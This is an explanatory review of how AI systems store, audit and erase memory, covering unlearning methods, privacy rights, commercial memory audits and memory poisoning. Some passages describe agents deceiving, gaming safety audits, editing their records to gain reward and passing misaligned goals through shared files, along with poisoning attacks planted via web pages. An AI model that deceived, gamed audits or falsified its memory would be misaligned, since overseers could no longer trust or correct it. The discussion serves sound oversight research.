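# Auditable and forgettable memory in AI systems: erasing knowledge, correcting it, and logging reasoning for alignment checks

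## Where does an AI system keep what it knows, and what would it mean to audit or erase it?

Auditable memory in an AI system is memory that people outside the system can read and check. Forgettable memory is memory from which they can remove a chosen item without breaking the rest. Ordinary databases have offered both for decades. Systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer them only in part, because they store information in several places, one of which contains no readable records. Users, regulators and security researchers want some of this information erased, including personal details, outdated facts and instructions that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies whether a system does what its developers intend, want to know what information a system was using when it acted.

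### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, checks which token (a word or piece of a word) it predicts next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The developer freezes the weights after repeating this process over as many as trillions of tokens. The finished model runs without the training text and has no index linking its weights back to specific documents. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

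Retrieval adds passages to a model's context, the text it works from at that moment, without changing its weights. A search program looks through a store of documents or notes and picks the passages that seem relevant to the question.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes one step of an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as files, programs or the web) as

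$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $x_t$ is the new input, such as a user's message, and $g_t$ is the current goals. $M_t$ is the external memory, a store outside the weights $\theta$, and $R$ is the retrieval step that selects from it. The model receives what is inside the brackets as context. A second equation, $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$, describes how the agent then rewrites its memory, given the result $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Neither equation includes logs of past activity, which people keep for other people to read and which an agent can run without.

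### One address in four places

Suppose a user gives a shopping assistant her home address, and two years later she moves. Her old address was first held in the context of a conversation. She and the company that runs the assistant can read it there, a text search can find it, and deleting it means cutting the words or ending the session. Information in context can also be lost unintentionally. When a conversation outgrows the available space, many systems condense the older part into a summary, then condense the summary. In an example of Du's, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first round but is gone by the third. The software that runs the model also keeps intermediate results in a cache to save computing. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes this cache as session memory that need not outlast the conversation.

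Deleting text from the context does not remove copies that have already left it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists where these may be: summaries, logs, caches, queues of text waiting for training, and the effects of tools the agent has already used.

One such copy is the note that the assistant writes to its external memory, perhaps a database row with an "address" field. This copy is easy to correct or erase, because one command changes the row and another deletes it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes such memory as visible, editable units, and *Deep Research* (2025) describes how software maintains it through explicit commands, such as ADD and UPDATE in the memory framework Mem0. But a fact seldom stays in one row. Xu and colleagues trace an old address from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response.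 If the operator deletes only the record, the cache can still expose the address, a problem they call split forgetting. A full deletion also has to reach the search index and the backups, which could otherwise restore the address months later.

The operator can read all of this, but the user sees only what the product displays, which can be much less. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, fed invented personas with about 83 personal attributes each to five commercial agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) through ordinary-looking chats. They then deleted the chat history, left the stored memory on, and compared what the memory page showed with what the agents disclosed under direct questioning. On average, questioning revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did; Gemini and Copilot displayed none. After the researchers had used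 every deletion control and waited 48 hours, all five agents still disclosed some persona information, in about 2% of answers for Claude and 18% for ChatGPT. The personas had rare values to rule out lucky guesses, which works better for a street address than for relationship status. Researchers have proposed rules for how agents should write, label and clean such memories, but in mid-2026 users of these products could not rely on the deletion controls.

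The address also appears in logs. An activity log records inputs, tool calls, outputs and times, so it contains the address in both the user's message and the call to the delivery service. A developer may also store the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts, and the address may appear there in a line about shipping times. The developer's staff and any auditors they admit can read these logs, but the user usually cannot. A search for the street name misses phrases such as "her flat by the harbour". A search by meaning catches that phrase but also returns much unrelated material. Deleting the entry is technically simple, but it leaves the evidence incomplete.

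Knowledge is hardest to audit or erase when it is in the weights. The address can get there only through training, either because it was on a web page the developer collected or because the developer fine-tuned a model on users' conversations. *Route to Remember* (2026) proposes deliberately training a user's memories into the weights, because an agent that keeps them as text has to reread them at every turn. This memory did well on recent material, but it faded as facts aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed remedy is to check its answers against a text store, which requires keeping a readable copy of the memories.

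Language models' weights hold personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and gave models trained on it up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each one. Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of them exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7% overall. The test covered no home addresses, although *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) cites earlier work that extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2. Pythia dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, but researchers keep using it because its training text is public. For most newer models, outsiders can't check completions against the training text.

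Nobody can read a street address directly from a model's weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *MLPs are Hebbians* that factual knowledge resides in the MLP layers, blocks of weights that recur throughout the network. This identifies a type of component, but not the particular weights that produce one address. Those weights also affect other outputs. In the *Memorization Sinks* (2025) experiments, researchers could remove odd strings planted in the training data with little harm to the model, but removing memorised passages of natural text tended to weaken its general command of language. An address in an ordinary sentence probably behaves more like the natural text.

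*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting from a model is unlike deleting from a database. A database row has its own location and can be emptied without changing the rows around it, whereas a fact in a model's weights is spread over many numbers that it shares with other facts. Adapters are a partial exception. A developer can put new memories into an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model without changing the original ones. If an adapter holds only one user's facts, the developer can delete the whole adapter.

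### Inspecting, correcting, suppressing, removing, proving

An auditor can read a store or a log directly, but to inspect weights, they mostly have to question the model and judge by its answers, as Subramani and colleagues did. If the model completes a phone number, the auditor knows the number is in the weights, but if it fails, they know only that this particular prompt did not bring it out.

Correcting means replacing a wrong value with a right one. In a store this is an overwrite, while in the weights it is done by knowledge editing, a targeted change meant to replace one stated fact with another. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has also tested for traces of the old value.

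Suppression stops a model from revealing knowledge that its weights still hold. A developer can train the model to decline to answer, or leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. Filters take little effort to add and work immediately. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter may have to contain the information it blocks, such as a list of addresses that must not be revealed.

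Removing, for weights, has an exact definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $D_f$ the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. The rest, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, is the retain set, on which the model should perform as before. Training is a procedure $A$ with some chance in it, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different weights. Xu and colleagues call unlearning exact when the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as $A(D_r)$, the weights of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch meets this definition by construction and is often prohibitively expensive, so most methods alter the existing weights and hope to land close by. (Researchers use "unlearning" for removal and for suppression alike, and dispute whether they should.)

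Even exact removal does not guarantee that a model can't produce or use the removed information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without it still learns what phone numbers look like and may produce that number. A user can also type the missing information into the context, and the model will reason with it as if it had never been removed.

Proof of removal must convince someone who has no reason to trust the operator. Xu and colleagues require that what remains of the information stay below a limit fixed in advance, on every path by which it could return and for every kind of access and time tested. Useful performance must stay above a second limit, and any change in unrelated behaviour must stay within a third limit. Passing shows removal only for the paths that were tested.

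### Danger, privacy and inaccuracy

How much of this is necessary depends on why someone wants the information gone.

When the motive for erasure is danger, the worry is a determined person who wants to make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Erasure succeeds if this person gets no useful help from the model, whatever prompts or further training they try. Which documents the model learned from hardly matters. Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules follow from a high-school chemistry course, which nobody proposes to delete, so there may be no well-defined forget set to remove. The typical failure, in the scheme of Xu and colleagues, is a skill that is suppressed but recoverable. A filter is especially weak when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

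For privacy, the most important thing is to erase every copy of a person's data, because one forgotten backup is a failure even if no attacker ever looks for it. Under Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in certain circumstances have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay". What the law requires for model weights is less settled. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without consent, hiding the model's output does not obviously resolve the objection. Yet Bogen and colleagues also cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court let Google hide information from its search results in the relevant countries without necessarily deleting the underlying data. When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on the question, developers mainly argued that retraining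 to erase personal data was impractical and that output filters should be enough, according to its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if people cannot exercise these rights over it. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the regulator concedes that erasure may require retraining the model or deleting it.

Inaccurate data needs a milder remedy than erasure. Article 16, under *Rectification and erasure*, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Du imagines an assistant that sends a birthday card to a user's ex-partner at an old address because nothing in its memory marks one address as newer than the other. To fix this, the system should use the current address and keep using it after the next update. It can keep the old address on file with an end date, and correctly reporting where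 the user lived in 2022 is not a failure.

The shopper's old address could come under either of the last two. If she only wants her parcels to arrive, overwriting one field is enough. If she moved to get away from someone who might still look for her through her old neighbours, she also needs the address removed from the summary, the cache, the backups, the logs and, if it ever reached them, the weights.

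### Why an auditor wants records kept

An alignment auditor checks whether a system did what its developers intended, and an agent's final output is rarely enough to tell. According to Du, one bad entry in memory can distort an agent's behaviour for many steps afterwards. A wrong answer may come from an entry the agent never wrote, a record it failed to retrieve, a detail lost in a summary, or poor reasoning from correct information. Many of these faults produce no error message. Du therefore recommends logging every write, read, update and deletion in an agent's memory, with the time, the trigger and the records involved, so that investigators can replay a failed episode with the memory altered and see whether the outcome changes. Reasoning traces may help explain why the agent acted, to the extent that they reflect what actually produced the action. But a log detailed enough to reconstruct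 what the system had stored also retains any information that someone has since asked to have erased.

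## Can the stored memories of an AI agent be read, corrected and deleted?

Because most external memory is text that a single command can change, it is the most promising place to look for memory that people can audit and erase. How far they can do so depends on how developers build the store. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposed four principles for building it:

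- Users can read the memories.
- Users can add memories and delete them.
- The memories are in a format that people can detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit them.

DeChant writes about episodic memory, a record of particular events the agent took part in, such as a purchase it made last Tuesday. Psychologists distinguish it from semantic memory, which is knowledge of general facts. Language models already hold this second kind in their weights.

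### The risks behind the principles

An agent that hides a plan for weeks has to keep track of what it did and what it told people, and DeChant argues that episodic memory would make this kind of deception possible. Simpler lies, such as denying everything, need no memory. The evidence for DeChant's argument is modest. In a simulation that put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law, the model deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad, but that scratchpad covered only one task, not several weeks of activity.

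Memory would also improve an agent's situational awareness, its understanding of its own circumstances. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits could learn when they tend to happen and what they contain, and behave well only during them. A more familiar problem is that an agent may keep information people don't want it to keep. A household robot that remembers everything lets one family member spy on the others, and companies or governments may want access to its memories too.

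Unpredictability is harder to plan for, because nobody knows before deployment which events an agent will store or how it will reuse them. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later wants cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat for sugar, because it remembers the errand but doesn't understand that the owner had permission. Recalled episodes also work much like examples in a prompt, and researchers have shown that enough examples can override a model's safety training. An unlucky selection of memories might do the same.

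Readable memories help against deception because nobody can watch everything an agent does, and supervisors will have to rely on its record. Plain text or video may be too bulky to use, so DeChant also accepts a compressed memory if people can get accurate and complete answers from it, including answers to questions such as "what was different this time?"

Deleting memories addresses unwanted retention and lets an owner remove an episode that the agent should not imitate. An owner can also steer an agent by adding memories, either a good example to follow or a bad one as a warning, and can give a fleet of agents the same memories so that they behave alike. These edits work only if each memory can be separated whole from the rest, which is the argument for a detachable format. Human episodic memories are spread over many regions of the brain, and DeChant accepts that an artificial memory built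 for clean removal may be less capable than one modelled on human memory.

The rule against self-editing protects the record as evidence. If developers reward an agent for good performance and the agent reports its performance from memory, it could earn more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant admits a tension, since the store has to be open to users while the agent that constantly works from it must not be able to edit it.

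### Keeping an agent's past from it

DeChant also claims that an agent's own history is the easiest kind of information to withhold from it. Public knowledge is hard to withhold because researchers cannot yet reliably delete facts from weights, and an agent with web access can look up whatever its developers left out of the training data, including examples of skills it lacks. But the agent's own history is not on the web. If it exists only in a store that people control, they can decide which parts the agent sees. For instance, they could remove every trace of past safety tests so that the agent cannot learn their pattern.

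This holds only if the store is the only record. Agents also leave traces in files and sent messages, which they can read again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could write these goals into stored memory for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

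An agent may also recognise a test without remembering an earlier one, so withholding its memories of past tests removes only one of several clues. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes this kind of evaluation gaming as a growing threat to audits.

### Agents that rewrite their own memories

The ban on self-editing is the principle furthest from current practice. In many agents, a language model selects what to record after a conversation, and the memory software later compresses, merges and discards entries, often using the model to choose the changes. Agents work this way because a full transcript is too long to reread at every step, and people are not going to edit the notes of millions of assistants. DeChant accepts that an agent shapes a memory when forming it, but objects to the agent changing it later.

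However, distortion can begin with the first note. Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers test the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes made the claim sound more certain than the user had, and the agents relied on it less after the researchers edited the notes. Later rewriting can also spread a fault. In a study of agents that distil reusable skills from their past work, deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, because the agents had already built other skills on them. Deleting those later skills as well recovered more of the lost performance, but not all of it.

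If an agent is never allowed to edit its stored memories, outdated facts build up in its memory. Developers could instead keep an original record that the agent cannot change, alongside a working copy that it can reorganise. An auditor could compare the two to see what the agent had changed. But deleting a fact would then mean removing it from every copy.

### What commercial agents show and what they keep

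The FORGETMENOT audit by Jarin and colleagues separates visible memory, which a user can open on a settings page, from internal memory, which the agent can draw on but the user cannot see. They had no access to the companies' servers, so they inferred what internal memory held from the agents' answers. If an agent could state a persona's rare medical condition in a new chat, it must have stored the condition somewhere.

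In the basic version of the test, the invented personas never asked the agent to remember anything. To examine what it had stored, the researchers opened the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute in turn. They repeated the questions after deleting everything they could. With all its variants, the audit included about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026.

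| Agent | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes given in reply to the general question | Attributes given when asked one by one | Direct answers that still disclosed an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 27% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 24% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 13% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 0.6% |

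Claude's memory page displayed as many attributes as one-by-one questions drew out, so a readable page is evidently feasible in a commercial product. The general question, which most users would naturally ask, worked badly in nearly every system. Even specific questions missed some information. For example, Copilot denied having a persona's date of birth when the researchers asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to a differently worded prompt. This is a difficulty for DeChant, who allows compressed memories that people read by asking the agent questions, because the agent's answers did not reveal everything it held.

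The assistants also stored some memories by accident. In a second version of the test, the persona pasted in an email or document that happened to contain a word such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot stored 65% of the attributes, up from 40%, and Claude stored 47%, up from 31%. Claude kept half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, from pasted text, but none from ordinary chats.

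An agent can also disclose what it has stored to people outside the conversation. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself during the experiments. With all its memory switched on, its messages to an outside recipient disclosed the attribute under test 31.9% of the time. Over the whole experiment, 59 attributes were disclosed at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name, although the persona had mentioned none of them in the current conversation.

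The deletion figures in the table cover only direct questions after ordinary chats, so ChatGPT's figure is higher than its overall average of 18%. Jarin and colleagues describe no control account that had never been given the facts, which would have shown how often an agent guesses a persona's gender or household size correctly. But guessing cannot explain every disclosure, since ChatGPT still disclosed a case of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. Gemini lacked the option to delete all memories that Google's help pages describe, so the researchers could only repeat the steps for deleting the chat history. Its disclosures in reply to direct questions still fell from 10% to zero, perhaps because a deletion takes a day or two to spread through Google's systems.

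### Copies that outlive the original

Outsiders cannot see why a deleted fact survives inside ChatGPT. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built their own memory system so they could follow a "forget me" request through it. They describe the work in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study from the software company Workday.

They took 500 chat histories from a public benchmark and hid three invented codes in each, in sentences of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". Nobody could guess such a code, so an agent that produced one must have had it in memory. The system stored each history in one of three forms: the user's own words, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. The researchers then tried to get the codes out by asking for them outright, by asking what the agent recalled about the user, and by posing as developers. For each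 type of probe $\ell$ they computed an extraction rate,

$$\text{AER}_\ell = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c_i \in C} \mathbf{1}\,[\,c_i \in r_{i,\ell}\,],$$

which is the share of the codes $C$ that appear word for word in the agent's replies $r_{i,\ell}$.

Summarising improved privacy. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, storing key facts in place of the user's own words cut extraction of the codes from 73% to 29%, while correct answers to questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. When the agent stored the user's own words, retrieving more entries per question made it more useful but also made the codes easier to extract. With summaries, retrieving more entries did not affect extraction, because codes that the summariser had dropped could not be retrieved.

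A summary is also a second copy, and here deletion failed. To measure what was left, the researchers applied a deletion method to the memory $M$ and repeated the probes, keeping separate scores for each tier $t$ of the store (original text and summaries):

$$\text{FRS}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{AER}_t(\text{forget}(M, c, \text{mode}),\, c)\big].$$

This part of the experiment used 50 histories. When the original text was the only memory, scrubbing it cut the share of codes Gemma could extract from 79% to zero. When the system had also written key-fact summaries, Gemma could still extract 21% of the codes after the original was scrubbed, the same as with no deletion. The results for GPT-4o-mini were similar, at 22% after deletion and 20% without it. Three other methods also treated the summary, by rewriting it from cleaned text, deleting it, or replacing the code with a redaction mark. All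 three reduced extraction to zero on both models.

The 21% mostly reflects how often the summariser copied a meaningless code. Summarisers are meant to keep facts such as a home address or a diagnosis, so real facts would probably survive more often. They would also survive in paraphrase, which a search for an exact string cannot detect. The study did not test caches or the numerical index that the retrieval step searches.

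An operator can delete derived copies only if it knows which they are, so the system needs provenance, a record of where each memory came from and what the system derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every passage in the summariser's input as a source of the resulting summary. When a passage is deleted, LinEra uses cryptography to make everything recorded as derived from it unreadable. How much memory is lost depends on how much text goes into each summary. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns removed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and the score for answering questions from what remained fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. A developer who expects deletion requests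 therefore has good reason to limit how much text each summary covers.

### Poisoned memories and how to find them

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful entries in an agent's memory. An attacker with access to the store can write them directly. Lin and colleagues survey attacks that don't need this access and instead work through ordinary conversation with the agent, or through a web page or document it reads during a task. The agent records what it has seen, then retrieves the note weeks later in another session and acts on it. A filter that examines one session at a time cannot connect the planted entry to the harm.

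Success rates for attacks that plant entries in an agent's memory depend heavily on which attempts researchers count. One attack worked in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted entry, but in only 35.6% of all attempts. Screening new entries has limited effect because a plain false statement looks like any other fact. Giving less weight to untrusted sources catches more false statements, but can also exclude true information from them.

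If some poison gets through, the operator has to work out which entry caused the trouble. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose a method for doing this after the event. The auditor starts from a harmful episode, consisting of a question $q^*$, the agent's harmful output $y^*$ and the entries it retrieved. The auditor takes one of those entries, $m_i$, out of the store $M$, runs the agent again on the same question, and measures how much the harm falls:

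$$\text{CMIS}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\big(q^*,\, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big)$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval step, $f$ is the agent, and $h$ scores harm as 1 or 0. If the agent buys the wrong product with the entry in place and the right one without it, the entry scores 1. The auditor does this for every retrieved entry in every harmful episode and adds up the scores.

Replay has a blind spot. Suppose two poisoned entries each suffice to mislead the agent. Taking out either one changes nothing, because the other still does the damage, and both score 0. MemAudit therefore adds a test of the whole store. A small language model compares entries on similar topics and looks for contradictions, giving each entry the score

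$$\text{CAS}(m_i) = \sum_{n \in N_i} s(m_i, n)\, d(m_i, n),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of entries on topics close to that of $m_i$, $s$ is closeness in meaning and $d$ is the degree of contradiction. An entry scores high if it disagrees with many others on its own subject. After putting both scores on a common scale, the auditor combines them, with a weight of 0.6 on replay and 0.4 on contradiction, ranks all the entries and deletes those at the top. The store stays unchanged until the ranking is complete, so that an early deletion cannot distort later replays. Then the auditor runs the original tasks again to check the repair.

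Tan and colleagues tested this repair on two kinds of agent with poisoned memories. One answered multiple-choice questions, and the poison made it answer wrongly whenever a certain word appeared. The other shopped online, and the poison steered it to one brand. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero on the questions and from 83.3% to zero on the shopping task. The highest success rate after repair was 10%, with a DeepSeek model on the questions. Deleting the same number of entries at random left success rates between 49% and 87%. The method needs both replay and the contradiction test, since replay alone left 28% to 48% and the contradiction test alone left 32% to 50%.

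These results are very good, but the test conditions were favorable. The harm score checked for the attacker's own target, such as a purchase of the chosen brand, whereas a real auditor would have to work out what counts as harm. The zeros also depend on the weighting. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 on replay, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded, and an operator who does not know which entries are poisoned has no obvious way to find the right setting.

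The method also fails abruptly once enough of the store is poisoned. On the questions, it worked with up to 20% of the store poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the repair. In the shop, it failed somewhere between 15% and 24%. At those levels the poisoned entries reinforce one another, so removing a few has little effect, and they no longer look out of place. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole store in such cases.

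False positives are a larger gap, because Tan and colleagues name the removal of useful memories as a risk but don't report how often it happens. In the question test, a defeated attack means the agent answered correctly, so enough good entries survived to answer those questions, but nobody checked what else the agent had lost. A true entry can easily contradict its neighbours. For example, a new address contradicts the old one, and a rare allergy contradicts general advice about a medicine. Setting suspect entries aside for a person to review would make such mistakes reversible.

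### Memories that turn harmful without an attacker

MemAudit looks for planted entries, but an agent's memory can also become unsafe through ordinary use. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant whose user reports that coffee cured a headache. The assistant stores this as a success. After more positive reports, it ends up recommending four or five cups of coffee for a headache, even though every entry it stored accurately records what the user said.

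Their benchmark has 108 requests for advice, on subjects such as health, finance and food safety, and 83 tasks in which the agent uses tools such as email. Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the agent's response is added to its memory after every round. In half the runs, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. The researchers had already filled the memories with a mixture of sound and misleading entries, so the experiment shows how a flawed memory develops, but not how often a clean one goes wrong.

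Memory clearly did harm on the advice questions. By the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 21% of cases without memory and 55% with it. When the simulated user gave feedback that rewarded shortcuts, the figure rose to 80%. Averaged over nine models, the third-round rate of unsafe advice was about 75% without this feedback and 86% with it. These comparisons within one round are more reliable than the rise from round to round, because some models without memory also did worse in later rounds, which suggests that the later questions were harder.

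The tool tasks provide much less evidence that memory causes unsafe behavior. In these tasks, an agent might forward a colleague's salary or phone number because it came up in a search. In the third round, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 89% of cases both with and without a memory.

Xie and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for correcting their own memories, which DeChant's fourth principle forbids, and it usually helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice in the third round fell from 55% to 14%, and from 80% to 30% under biased feedback. A written instruction to be careful with retrieved memories lowered the rates less, to 32% and 66%. The agents also had a web search tool for the advice questions, so the improvement there can't be attributed to self-editing alone. On the tool tasks, where they had only the correction tool, Gemini's rate fell from 84% to 63%.

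Self-correction sometimes backfired. With A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system that links and reorganises its entries, the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe actions on the tool tasks from 72% to 84% in the third round. Most models also got worse at telling misleading entries from sound ones as the rounds went on. Even the newest models tested, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are now old, and current models may be better at this.

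Even so, an absolute ban on self-editing looks too strict, because an agent that can't correct a bad entry has to keep using it until a person notices. But the benchmark didn't test the case DeChant had in mind, in which an agent has a reason to falsify its record. Letting agents correct entries while keeping the earlier versions where they can't access them would allow them to fix errors without erasing the original record.

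### Five requirements that an auditor could test

Lin and colleagues turn such ideas into a specification they call verifiable memory governance. It has five parts, or primitives, each with a condition that an evaluator can check on the memory $M_t$ at time $t$.

- **Write authorisation.** Every entry has an authenticated source, and that source had permission to write it when it did.
- **Provenance visibility.** An authorised auditor can trace every entry back through all the summaries and merges to the event that first produced it.
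- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** A search returns only what the person or agent behind it may see. For a query $q$ from a principal $\pi$, $R(q, \pi, M_t) \subseteq \{m \in M_t : \pi \in \text{scope}(m)\}$.
- **Rollbackability.** The operator can restore the memory to an earlier time $t_0$, so that $L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$. $L$ is the memory in live use, and $P_t$ strips out whatever people have since deleted or placed off limits.
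- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion $F_X$ of some target $X$, the chance that a test question brings it out stays below a limit fixed beforehand: $\Pr_{q \sim Q_X}[\text{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1] \le \varepsilon$.

DeChant mostly writes as if an agent had one user with one set of wishes. Lin and colleagues consider shared memories, such as a restricted software configuration that an assistant keeps for a project team. When a member leaves, the assistant must stop using the configuration in notes for that person. If the member returns, the assistant must not keep refusing because it remembers refusing before. If the team deletes the configuration and later restores a backup, $P_t$ must prevent the configuration from coming back.

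The scheme lets an agent change its own memories if it has permission, the change leaves a trace and the operator can reverse it. This is more practical than DeChant's rule, but an authorised agent can still record something false, so Lin and colleagues call for a separate fact check before anyone acts on a stored value.

An empty store would pass several of these tests, so the specification also requires the agent to reach a set score on tasks that need memory, and that score must be higher than any it gets with its memory switched off. The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters. On the direct questions from FORGETMENOT, ChatGPT would have passed the forgetting test after ordinary chats only if $\varepsilon$ were at least about 0.27, and few people would call that forgetting.

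### Memories that are no longer text

Nearly all these methods rely on memories that someone can read, or at least pick out one at a time. According to Taylor, current systems store their memories and communicate with other systems in text. Future systems might instead store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers with no direct translation into words, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Taylor warns that either change "could undermine oversight".

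Lin and colleagues describe an early example, MemT-1.0, which stores each new memory as a change to a matrix while its trained weights stay fixed. To correct a fact in this system, an engineer needs evidence of which changes make the system recall that fact. Keeping a text copy of the memories does not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, an agent that reused a stored numerical state could reach a different decision from one that recomputed the state from the same visible text. The stored state carried information from the situation in which the system had built it, and an auditor who read only the text would have missed that information.

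A memory of this kind can still satisfy some of DeChant's principles. If each user has a separate matrix, the operator can detach it, delete it or restore an earlier version. But the matrix has no separate entries, so MemAudit has nothing to take out and replay, and a redaction mark has no string to replace. An auditor can still question the agent, but that approach has the gaps that FORGETMENOT found. If the agent learns by continually updating weights that all its users share, removing one person's address becomes an unlearning problem, the same as removing a fact from a trained model.

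## How is unsafe knowledge removed from a trained model?

Because retraining from scratch is usually too expensive, most unlearning methods fine-tune the finished model to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Xu and colleagues give the general form as a weighted sum,

$$L = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}},$$

sometimes with an extra penalty for moving far from the original weights. The retain loss measures performance on the retain set. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

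### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes the next token of a text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set $D_f$. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

This loss has no lower limit because it is the logarithm of the answer's probability. Cutting that probability from one in a million to one in ten billion reduces the loss by the same amount as cutting it from certainty to one in ten thousand. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and because those weights serve many other purposes, the model loses its general abilities too.

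Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called this catastrophic collapse and measured it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one that had never seen the chosen authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. On the larger tasks, its score never reached 0.05. Adding a retain loss did not prevent the decline, and models unlearned this way often produced gibberish. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

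### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss that stops pushing by itself. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the text to forget:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big], \qquad r = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

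Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, so $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original one. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive setting chosen by the developer. The loss cannot fall below zero. Each training step has the same direction as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}.$$

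Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the original model gave a sentence a probability of 0.2. At the start of unlearning, the probability is still 0.2, so $W = 0.4/0.4 = 1$ and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once the probability has fallen to 0.002, $W = 0.004/0.202 \approx 0.02$, so the push is about 2% as strong as in gradient ascent.

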